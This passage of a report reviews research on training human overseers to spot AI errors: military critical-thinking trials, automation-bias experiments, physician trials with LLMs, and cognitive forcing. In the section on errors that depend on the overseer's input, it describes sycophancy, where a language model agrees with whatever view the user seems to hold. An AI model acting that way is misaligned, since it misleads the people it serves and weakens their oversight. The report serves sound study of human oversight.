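The expert was the retired naval officer who designed the scenarios. He knew what he intended the aircraft to be doing, so his answer counts for more than an ordinary opinion. But he made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, and another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

Officers can also agree with an expert for bad reasons. A related method called ShadowBox deals with this by teaching the reasons as well as the answer. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how trainees rank several options and write down why, then receive carefully prepared accounts of the thinking behind an expert's decision.

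Cohen and colleagues also measure accuracy by how far the officers agreed with one another. They used a formula from information theory that gives 0 when everyone picks the same answer and a larger number as the answers spread out. In the second trial, the figure fell from 0.31 to 0.22. This is a drop of 29%, not the 41% they report. They seem to have divided the difference by the later figure instead of the earlier one. They made the same mistake in the first trial, where the 14% they report should be about 13%. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since people who have just taken the same course may all make the same mistake.

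Trained officers did not lose confidence, although the course spent hours showing them how they could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between an officer's first and second choices. The gap widened by 12.5% in the first trial, which could be due to chance, and by 20% in the second, which is borderline statistically significant. They welcome the increase, but accuracy improved in only one scenario in each trial, so some officers may have become more confident in the other scenario without becoming more accurate.

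### The Army trial

The Army test was closer to an overseer's job, because officers had to evaluate a conclusion that someone else had reached. They read about Arisle, an invented island that its neighbour Mainlandia had invaded. Each problem gave some facts and then an assessment, for example that most islanders opposed the invaders and would generally support American troops. The officers rated their agreement with the assessment from 1 to 5 and explained their rating. Then they read new information, only some of which supported the assessment, and rated their agreement again. The main difference from an overseer's work is that they weren't told an AI system, or any other authority, had produced the assessment.

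Cohen and colleagues gave 90 minutes of training to officers at Fort Lewis and used officers at Fort Riley as the control group. They left out six people, four of whom had received the training handbook but not the lectures and exercises, which left 29 trained officers and 8 controls. Because the groups came from different bases, any other difference between the bases could be mistaken for an effect of training. The controls had also served longer, an average of 13 years compared with 10. Everyone took a test beforehand, which helps to adjust for differences in skill, but eight controls are too few for a dependable comparison.

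Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that trained officers "generated more accurate arguments", but their results are more modest. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect. Researchers usually want this probability to be under 0.05.

| | Trained | Controls | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per answer | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
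| Average quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| Share of statements that were neutral | 25% | 39% | 0.01 |

Trained officers did not reliably give more or better arguments, but they included less material that counted neither for nor against the assessment. The abstract appears to combine this gain in relevance with a separate finding that trained officers' ratings were closer to an expert's on some problems. It would have been fairer to describe the arguments as "more relevant".

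Even the gain in relevance is less certain than it looks. The researchers treated 408 statements as independent, but the controls' 74 statements came from only eight people. One or two controls who often wrote irrelevant remarks could account for much of the difference.

The researchers judged accuracy by comparing officers' ratings with those of a retired lieutenant general. Trained officers' ratings were significantly closer to his than the controls' were on two of the eight problems. If training had no effect, there would still be a 6% chance of at least two such results in eight independent comparisons, and the researchers made many other comparisons. Only about 18 officers answered each problem after the training, and only about four of those were controls.

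The general was not an obviously reliable standard either. The general and a second expert, a major in the reserves, differed by about 1.2 points on average on the five-point scale. On one of the two successful problems, the trained officers were only 0.7 points closer to the general than the controls were.

This was the problem about the islanders' loyalties. Cohen and colleagues emphasise it because the general had predicted that training would help most there, which makes a lucky result less likely. But their figures suggest a different interpretation. They scored accuracy as 5 minus the distance between an officer's rating and the general's, and confidence as the distance between the officer's rating and the middle of the scale, which stood for "don't know".

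| Islanders' loyalties | Trained | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.321 | 3.625 |
| Confidence | 0.679 | 1.375 |
| Total | 5.000 | 5.000 |

The scores add up to 5 in both groups, so the general's answer was almost certainly "don't know". Officers became more accurate on this problem by becoming less sure. Training that merely made them hesitant would have had the same effect, so the result is not evidence that training helps people tell a sound assessment from a faulty one. "Don't know" may well have been the best answer, since the evidence about the islanders was mixed, and the experiments with film questions showed that an overseer who can say so is valuable.

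The results on two other problems are more encouraging. Compared with controls, trained officers agreed more with an assessment the general strongly agreed with, and disagreed more with one he disagreed with. Better discrimination would produce this pattern, but overall hesitancy or an overall readiness to accept or reject assessments would not. However, the pattern comes from only two of the eight problems, and on one of the others the controls were slightly closer to the general.

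Officers who had given the most arguments before the training benefited most from it. For those who had given few, it made little difference to how many they gave. This fits the earlier point that the method relies on what a person already knows about the field. An organisation that sends its newest overseers on such a course first may therefore be sending those who will gain least.

### Problems that nobody practised

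An overseer will not meet the same cases at work she practised in class, so transfer matters more than anything she does during the course. The American trials used new scenarios in their final tests, but these closely resembled earlier ones, and the trials did not establish what caused any improvement. Helsdingen (2008), in *Training Complex Judgment*, criticised earlier trials, including those of Cohen and his colleagues, for having few participants and little control over the order of lessons or when instructors stepped in. A well-timed hint from a good instructor might improve judgement as much as the method itself.

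Helsdingen ran two field studies of her own, with help from the Dutch navy's operational school and an air force weapons unit. She and her colleagues later published two such studies in *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* (2010). All participants worked through the same practice scenarios, but only half also received instruction in critical thinking. Any improvement from practice alone will therefore appear in both groups, which makes this a much better comparison than the first Navy trial, where the control group spent the time on psychological tests and discussions of their jobs.

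The first study used a simplified training environment. Participants given the extra instruction made better decisions during training and in the test afterwards. The second used a realistic environment, where the instruction improved people's decisions and how they reached them, specifically on types of problem they had not practised.

The second result is the best evidence in these trials that the method could help with unfamiliar cases. If practice alone is enough for familiar problems, a method for examining arguments should help most with problems that practice hasn't covered, and it did. But the new problems still came from the participants' own field. A similar result would be a claims handler training on floods and then doing better on landslips. That wouldn't show whether she would also do better at reviewing medical claims.

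The order of practice may matter too. *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning* (Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer, 2011) compared people who practised judgement tasks in random order with people who practised one type at a time. Some participants answered critical thinking prompts before or after a task. Prompts after the task significantly improved transfer for those who practised in random order. Prompts before the task slightly helped those who practised one type at a time.

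According to Helsdingen, mixed practice helps because people have to notice what successive tasks have in common and how they differ, and so they learn something more general than the solution to one type of problem. A prompt after the task gives them a reason to make that comparison. In a course for claims handlers, this would mean mixing flood, theft and fire claims, and asking trainees after each decision what they had assumed. Trainees may find this harder and make more mistakes. Helsdingen warns that performance during training doesn't necessarily show how much people are learning, so poor scores in class are not in themselves a reason to abandon mixed practice.

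### A tool in place of a course

In the experiment with the imaginary explosion, Schraagen and colleagues instead built Cohen's ideas into a computer display that people used while deciding. The results therefore show how critical thinking affects decisions when a tool makes people go through the steps, but not whether people would still go through them once the tool is gone.

Participants played crisis managers after an explosion in a road tunnel. The cause could be an accident, an attack by Al Qaeda or an attack by anti-globalists. After learning the typical signs of each, they read 13 messages per scenario and chose the most likely cause. One group saw only the messages. Another saw them in a table with the three causes across the top. The third group also filled in the table, colouring each cell green, yellow or red according to how well the message supported that cause. Filling in the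 table is close to a method intelligence analysts use, called analysis of competing hypotheses.

In half of the scenarios, the first few messages all pointed to a wrong cause. The group that filled in the table chose the right cause 80% of the time there, compared with 60% for each of the other groups. When the messages came in random order, the table made little difference (65% against 58%). Across both kinds of scenario, the figures were 73% and 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

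The tool may have helped by stopping people from reading too much into neutral messages. When the early evidence was misleading, people without any support later picked 23% of the neutral messages as evidence for their conclusion, compared with 13% for people who filled in the table. This result is promising because an overseer who has just read a recommendation is in a similar position to someone whose first few messages all support the same conclusion.

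The result is also fragile. The advantage over people who saw only the messages was just large enough to be statistically significant, while the advantage over people with the unfilled table was not significant. After a first look at the results, the researchers also excluded the first two scenarios, treating them as practice. When the early messages were misleading, the right answer had four messages in its favour and each of the others had three, so a person could have found it by counting green cells, which is rarely possible with real evidence. On the other hand, the researchers had fixed the right answer in advance, so accuracy did not depend on one expert's opinion of an ambiguous case.

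Confidence was about the same with and without the tool, at around 60 out of 100. People who filled in the table took 191 seconds to reach a decision, compared with 102 seconds for people who saw only the messages. An overseer with 100 cases a day would need almost two and a half extra hours to use the table for all of them, so she would have to choose which cases warrant it.

The quick test is meant to guide that choice, but none of these trials measured whether it works. The Army course left it out. The Navy course taught it, but the researchers then stopped the scenario and told everyone to think, so officers never had to decide when thinking was worthwhile. The closest evidence is an Army pilot study from 1993, in which officers rated what influenced how they divided their attention among problems. Their ratings indicated that time, stakes and familiarity all mattered, but not that they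 weighed the three well.

### Using the skill without being asked

The Navy tests told officers exactly what to do, such as finding conflicting evidence and explaining it. Cohen and colleagues wrote the questions this way because otherwise only the trained officers would have known what the researchers wanted, and their higher scores might have reflected a wish to please. The tests therefore measured what officers could do when asked. Overseers at work don't get regular prompts to look for evidence that conflicts with a recommendation.

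*Critical Thinking Training for Army Officers* (Fischer, Spiker and Riedel, 2009) provides some evidence about when people think critically of their own accord. The researchers gave 26 people short descriptions of research and asked them to understand each one, judge it or just identify its topic. Participants were more likely to think critically when the information was conflicting, disordered or uncertain. They were no more critical of passages with a lot of substance than of thin ones, and under some conditions they were less critical.

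This experiment was small and did not test training. If the finding holds more widely, it is a problem for overseers of current AI systems, because a language model can give a wrong recommendation in clear, orderly and detailed prose, the kind least likely to make a reader suspicious. The overseer would have to look for conflicts with nothing in the text to prompt her.

The American trials also do not show how long the benefits last. Officers took the final test within hours of the training in the first Navy trial and the Army trial, and at the end of a two-week course in the second Navy trial. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that officers' old habits could return and call for later studies of how long the effects of the Army course last.

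The trainees liked the courses. In each Navy trial, more than 70% gave a positive rating, and 26 of the 29 trained Army officers thought the methods might be useful in the field. When the Army adapted the material for one of its staff college classes, students estimated that their expertise had grown by 20%. None of this is evidence that their judgement improved. One of the propositions Helsdingen attached to her dissertation is that satisfied students can be the result of bad training.

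### When the conclusion comes from an AI system

Cohen's team adapted the training for users of decision aids in the helicopter programme described earlier, but their chapter on the Navy trials gives no results for that version. None of the trials here can show whether training in argument leads people to reject more of an AI's wrong recommendations while still accepting the right ones.

Training in argument might not improve judgement, because it makes people better at finding excuses. The method's limit on excuses protects an overseer only if she applies it. In the second Navy trial, officers produced 27% more explanations of conflicting evidence after the course. An overseer who uses this skill to defend a wrong recommendation, without asking whether her explanations are believable, may overrely on the AI more than she did before training. A current AI system could make this easier by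 supplying the explanations.

The Army trial provides a little evidence on whether trained people make that check. Cohen and colleagues compared how officers changed their ratings after reading the new, mixed information. On one problem, controls tended to become more attached to their first view, whatever it was, while trained officers tended to move away from theirs and ended up closer to the general's view. On two others, trained officers seemed to hold on to their first view more than controls did, and again ended up closer to the general's. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trained officers had learned to explain evidence away only when the explanation was plausible. An overseer would need to do this too, but only the first of these three results was statistically significant, and it came from about 16 people.

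## Training people on the AI system's own errors

The accounts clerk looked closely at the £48,000 payment because the case seemed odd and a mistake would have been costly. If she had also known that her AI system tends to miss fraud when the new account is abroad, she would have had another reason to look, one she couldn't have found in the supplier's emails. Training on a system's own errors is meant to supply this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge is quicker to use than an argument, but it applies to only one system, and an unfamiliar case may produce an error that nobody has seen before.

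Such training takes five main forms.

| Form | What the trainee sees | What she should learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A statement that the system makes mistakes | To check its output | She believes the warning but doesn't check |
| Lesson | An account of how the system works | To predict where it will go wrong | She can describe the system but can't spot an error |
| Practice with feedback | Recommendations to judge, then the right answers | How far to trust the system, and on which cases | Nobody knows the right answers |
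| Failures met in training | The system failing without notice while she uses it | To keep checking | She checks only for that kind of failure |
| Learned map | Rules for when to follow the system and when to rely on herself | Where her current habits lead her wrong | The map doesn't cover a new case, or an update makes it false |

The experiments on failures met in training used older automation. The studies of lessons, practice and maps mostly used newer AI.

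### A warning compared with a failure

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs. They also had two other small tasks to do. They had already learned to find and manage faults without the aid.

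The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had spotted faults. For the others, the aid worked perfectly. In the test, it handled the first nine faults correctly but later missed two and misdiagnosed another. The results below leave out one student who didn't follow the instructions.

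| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

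Most students who had only been warned were unprepared for the first missed fault. The experiment had no unwarned group, so the warning may still have helped somewhat. Students who had met missed faults in training made far fewer omission errors at that point, although the percentages appear to represent only 2 of 11 students with this training and 8 of 10 without it.

By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned were doing almost as well as those who had been trained, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first one. Training let the other group learn it in a classroom, which is a large benefit if the first failure at work could kill someone but a small one if it would cost £20.

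The training did not reduce commission errors. Students who had learned that the alarm could miss a fault were no more careful about the diagnoses, and about three quarters of them followed the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But they didn't check any more than the others when the aid showed no fault.

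### From more checking to fewer errors

More checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, measured both in a similar simulation with 88 engineering students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. All were warned to cross-check the aid. For half, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. It then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

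Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed the aid's last wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail (4.5%). Seeing the aid fail early therefore seems to reduce commission errors when the later failure is of the same kind.

The benefit may not last, however. After 5 correct diagnoses, 6 of the 22 students who had not met an earlier failure made the error, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 of the students who had not met a failure made it, compared with 2 of those who had. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit survives a long run of good advice. The effect on checking did not shrink over the 20 correct diagnoses, during which students who had met a failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed and the others looked at 92.0%.

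Even thorough checking did not always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have exposed it. Four apparently hadn't taken in what they saw, and the fifth seems to have noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A trainer who counts clicks would have given all five full marks, so it is better to ask trainees what a reading showed and whether it fits the recommendation.

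These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their conclusion holds if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still made the error after encountering a failure, but it would be too strong to conclude that training has no effect.

None of this shows how training affects underreliance. Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses. In their simulation, students could use the readings to find out whether a diagnosis was right, so extra checking should have helped them tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, not just made them more suspicious. Overseers of current AI often have no such readings, and trainees who can't find out whether recommendations are right may reject more of them.

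### When a different part fails

An overseer may face a kind of failure that her training didn't cover, perhaps weeks after the training ended. One later experiment with older automation tested people on unfamiliar failures after a delay. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant. The automation always worked for some, sometimes missed a fault for others, and sometimes made a wrong diagnosis for the rest. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure.

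People who trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the automation gave a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. After training, the groups also differed in how much they trusted the automation, but those differences disappeared during the test.

Such specific learning is reasonable. A smoke detector that misses a fire is no reason to doubt the thermostat, and Bahner and colleagues regard the ability to tell a system's functions apart as desirable. They advise covering every function of the system in training, along with the ways each can fail.

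Trainers could follow that advice for an aid that sounds alarms and makes diagnoses, but it is much harder to follow for a language model. A claims handler may use one to summarise a file, extract dates, interpret a policy and draft a refusal. If each job can go wrong in five ways, she would have to see 20 failures in training, and the list would still be incomplete. But because the same model does all four jobs, an invented date in a summary may be a better reason to doubt its reading of the policy than a missed alarm was to doubt a diagnosis.

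### Lessons on how the system works

A good lesson lets the trainee predict a failure she hasn't seen before. For example, Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt (2021), in *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts*, describe a pilot in cloud whose weather display shows rain well to the left and a clear path ahead, but the sky through the windscreen looks darker ahead than to the left. A pilot who knows that the display updates slowly can work out that the rain shown on the left may now be straight ahead.

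In another of their examples, a traffic display suddenly shows an aircraft 100 feet directly below, although air traffic control hasn't mentioned any aircraft nearby. It is probably a ghost, which means the display is showing the pilot's own aircraft as if it were another. In both cases the pilot needs to know only a little about how the system gets its information, as long as that knowledge explains the error.

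Carroll and colleagues also want pilots to practise searching for what is missing. They cite research by Chen and Li in which people treated missing information much like information that agreed with everything else. They advise pilots to assume that the missing information would conflict, and to work out what to do in that case. Suppose a pilot near a small airport radios that he is five miles west, but another pilot's traffic display shows one aircraft five miles east and nothing to the west. The first pilot may have said "west" by mistake. Or there may be two aircraft, one missing from the display and the other not talking on the radio. If the second pilot considers only a mistake, he could fly into the aircraft missing from his display.

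Instructors can give this training inexpensively, for example by discussing a slide of conflicting displays, or by altering the weather briefing before a simulator flight so that it disagrees with a later broadcast. The recommendations draw on 51 publications, a questionnaire answered by 108 pilots and a simulator study of 36 more. Carroll and colleagues did not test whether pilots who receive the training make better decisions.

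Lessons about current AI are usually more general, and are called AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about large language models by playing the part of one being trained. They then rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group, a little over half a standard deviation higher. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations. The experiment was about persuasion, and neither measure shows whether someone can recognise a wrong recommendation. Someone who knows how a language model learns to predict words can still miss an invented date.

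*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes lessons that correct specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation always reflects how it reached its answer. The paper also notes that benchmark scores need translating for ordinary users. For example, a short report on which clauses a model tends to misread could help a claims handler more than the model's score of 85% on MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test.

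Some errors depend on what the overseer types. A model may agree with whatever view the user seems to hold, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If the handler writes "This looks like fraud, doesn't it?" and the model's answer is yes, she may mistake her own opinion for independent evidence. Koyuturk et al. (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, designed a lesson on this for people who rank items in survival scenarios with help from GPT-4o. Participants watch a general video about AI and sycophancy. Those in the experimental group then learn to monitor the AI's agreement and their own bias, and are taught five strategies for writing more critical prompts. A handler could apply the same idea by asking the model to assess the claim before she reveals what she thinks.

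### Doctors who had taken a course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports the most direct test of AI-trained overseers working with a language model, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

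| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

If the physicians did equally well on the three cases without errors, their reasoning scores on the three with errors fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

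Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse.

The size of the loss is also hard to interpret because the comparison group received correct advice. On three cases, the other group received wrong advice instead, so even a physician who ignored it would have missed the benefit of correct advice. To separate this effect from the harm done by wrong advice, the trial would have needed a third group with no AI.

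*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial that did include such a group. In it, 58 physicians in Pakistan, again all trained, worked through up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even after training they failed to benefit from some of its good advice. Together, the trials suggest that trained physicians are prone to both overreliance and underreliance.

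Students show the same difficulty. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their diagnoses more accurate.

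Hayden and colleagues found that the weakest students gained most. This would be expected if the chatbot knew more than those students did, but some of the gain may be due to chance, since people who do unusually badly at first tend to improve on a second attempt. The study had no comparison group that went without the lecture, so, like the trials with physicians, it measures how people perform after training but not how much the training helped.

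People who have taken such courses can probably still benefit from other help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, accuracy cues shown beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Practice when nobody has the right answer

Practice with feedback has an advantage over a lecture because trainees learn from their own mistakes with the system they will use. The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' study seem to have learned from such practice which of two AI teammates to believe. But feedback requires a right answer, and for some decisions the AI and the overseer are answering different questions.

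In child welfare, for example, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to prioritise. Suppose a tool like this predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years, but the staff member has to decide whether someone should visit the family now. A prediction of "no removal" can be correct for a family that badly needs a visit, so a trainer can't judge the staff member's decision by whether a court later removed the child.

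*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami et al., 2023) proposes a different standard for such work, critical use, which it defines as the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model does not. For example, the tool may have counted a family's earlier contacts with the county, while the caller has just explained that the grandmother moved in last week. A critical user asks whether the prediction already accounts for the grandmother's move and, if it doesn't, whether the move matters for the decision.

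In the randomised online experiment, novices practised many screening decisions quickly and without real consequences. Their pattern of disagreement with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they were using the case narratives, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on it. This is promising for unfamiliar cases, which are often unfamiliar to the AI because of a fact that only the overseer knows.

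Trainees who resemble experienced workers may still decide poorly. Experienced workers rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided otherwise, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential to skilled intuition. They may also have lacked skill with the tool. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), staff in Allegheny County had little or no opportunity to learn about it or how to work with it. A caller's account can give workers information the model lacks, but a vivid or prejudiced account may make their decisions worse.

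Trainers could reduce that risk by asking, for each disagreement, what information the trainee has that the model lacks, and whether that information would still change the decision if the family were of a different race or class. The answers wouldn't prove the trainee right, but they would expose some bad reasons for overruling the AI.

### A map of where people misjudge the system

With enough past cases, a computer can search for the system's weak spots and write the lesson. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to do this:

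1. Represent each past case as a point in a mathematical space, so that similar cases lie close together.
2. Search for neighbourhoods of cases in which people ought to rely on the AI differently from how they do now.
3. Have a language model describe each neighbourhood in words, revising the description by contrasting the cases inside it with those outside.
4. Teach people the resulting rules before they start work with the AI, a stage known as onboarding.

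For a claims handler, one rule might be "Check the AI's figure yourself when the invoice is handwritten", and another might be "Follow the AI on storm dates, even if the customer's date seems plausible". The second rule guards against underreliance, which a list of the AI's errors would not do. The method also avoids teaching people about weaknesses they already handle well, so it would leave out the first rule if every handler already checked handwritten invoices.

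In user studies, Mozannar and colleagues found that the method can make human-AI teams more accurate at detecting objects in images and answering questions. The method needs right answers and plenty of past cases, which both tasks have but unfamiliar situations lack.

A map may make an unfamiliar case more dangerous. The supplier's email about the takeover would look much like hundreds of honest emails about new bank details, so the computer might place it in their neighbourhood. If the rule there is "Follow the AI", the clerk will release the money more confidently than she would without a map. A safer map would also mark the areas with few past cases, where she should treat the AI's reliability as unknown.

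### New failures and updated models

Knowing a system's past errors helps people least with an error the system has never made. All five forms of training share this weakness to some degree. A map shows people exactly where to look, but only for errors in the record. A warning covers every error but doesn't show people where to look.

An update can also turn a good rule into a bad one. Suppose a handler working alone correctly decides 60 of every 100 claims with foreign invoices, and the AI correctly decides 40. A rule to rely on her own judgment for those claims gives her 20 more correct decisions per 100 than following the AI would. Then the developer improves the model, and it gets 90 right. The same rule now gives her 30 fewer correct decisions per 100. She may not notice, because if she always overrules the AI on these claims, she has little reason to examine its answers.

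Rules about an AI system's errors can become outdated quickly. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with ChatGPT-4o in 2025, and the later trial of accuracy cues used ChatGPT-5.1. A course based on the first model's mistakes might have misled physicians using the second. Trainers can retest an updated model on a fixed set of cases and withdraw rules that no longer hold, but overseers also need to know which version their rules describe.

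One reply is that people who encounter failures can learn something more general than a list of them. A trainee who encounters an invented source, then an overlooked document, then a misapplied rule may stop expecting any particular mistake and start checking routinely. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment kept up their extra checking through 20 correct diagnoses, so one failure can at least start a habit that lasts through a run of correct advice.

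There is only weak evidence that such a habit would extend to new kinds of failure. In the spacecraft experiments, students became more careful about the function that had failed but not about the other. But each group had seen only one kind of failure in training, and people who had seen several might have learned a broader lesson. To test this, researchers would need to train some people on one kind of failure and others on several, show both groups the same number of failures, and then present a kind that neither had seen.

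Trainers who try this should probably vary the check as well as the error. The handler can expose an invented source by trying to open it, an overlooked document by reading the file before the summary, and a misapplied rule by working through the rule herself. Those checks don't depend on knowing which model made the mistake, so they are more likely to remain useful after an update than a list of the model's weak spots.

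Checking everything this way would take too long. Using many failures in training may also lead trainees to overestimate how often the system fails. Trainers should state the system's real error rate, if it is known, and include correct recommendations that look suspicious, as a sound test of training would.

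## Prompts, explanations and opposing arguments at the moment of decision

The Navy officers looked for conflicting evidence because they were told to during the test. Software can likewise prompt an overseer on every case, just before she decides. It can hold back the AI's recommendation until she has thought about the case, explain the recommendation, show her evidence without a recommendation, or present two AI systems that disagree.

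Such an aid might improve an overseer's decisions only while it is on the screen, or it might teach her to reason the same way without it, which would make it a form of training. Few researchers have checked which happens.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). It interrupts hasty judgements through measures such as a checklist, a compulsory pause, or a requirement that a doctor consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

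*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an often-cited experiment. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, and explained its suggestion with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and recommended removing the wrong ingredient.

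Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The results below, from 199 people, are for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
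| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people without AI still did much better on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm the wrong suggestions caused.

Overall accuracy barely changed, however, because people in the forcing groups did worse when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that they got about 67% of those questions right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that forcing made people rely less on the AI's correct answers as well as its incorrect ones.

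The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out because the AI was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong on one question in 50, forcing would leave them with four or five fewer right answers in every 100. An organisation might still accept that loss if following a wrong recommendation did far more damage than rejecting a right one. It would also have to accept the delay, since a 30-second wait on each of 100 cases would take 50 minutes of an overseer's day.

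Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs. None of the designs asked people to explain how the suggestion could be wrong, so the experiment didn't test anything like the crystal ball technique. People who trusted a design more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If an organisation lets its overseers choose their preferred design, they may choose one that does little to protect them from the AI's errors.

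Other tests have had mixed results. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation so that they had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026), describing what seems to be the same research, reports that a partial solution worked better than no explanation but not as well as a complete one.

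*AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a person who stops to think about a meal can look at the picture and see the bread, while someone judging a patient's future violence may have nothing comparable to look at. Even without AI, about half of the participants found the right ingredient in the pictures that the AI misread. Cognitive forcing gives an overseer time to use what she knows, so it will probably help least in unfamiliar cases where she knows little. In those cases, answering first may also lead her to defend a guess.

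### Why explanations can increase overreliance

In experiments, overseers who can see an AI's reasons often fail to notice when those reasons are bad. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which an intervention, such as adding explanations, improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm and six in which it had no clear effect. Some experiments may appear in more than one group.

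Vasconcelos and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can make matters worse. It may make the AI seem more trustworthy, whatever the explanation contains. It may also focus the person's attention on the AI's answer, so that she thinks less about the alternatives.

An explanation may also not save any work. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage with an AI's help. To check the AI's explanation, they had to read the passage, which was most of the work of answering the question themselves. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

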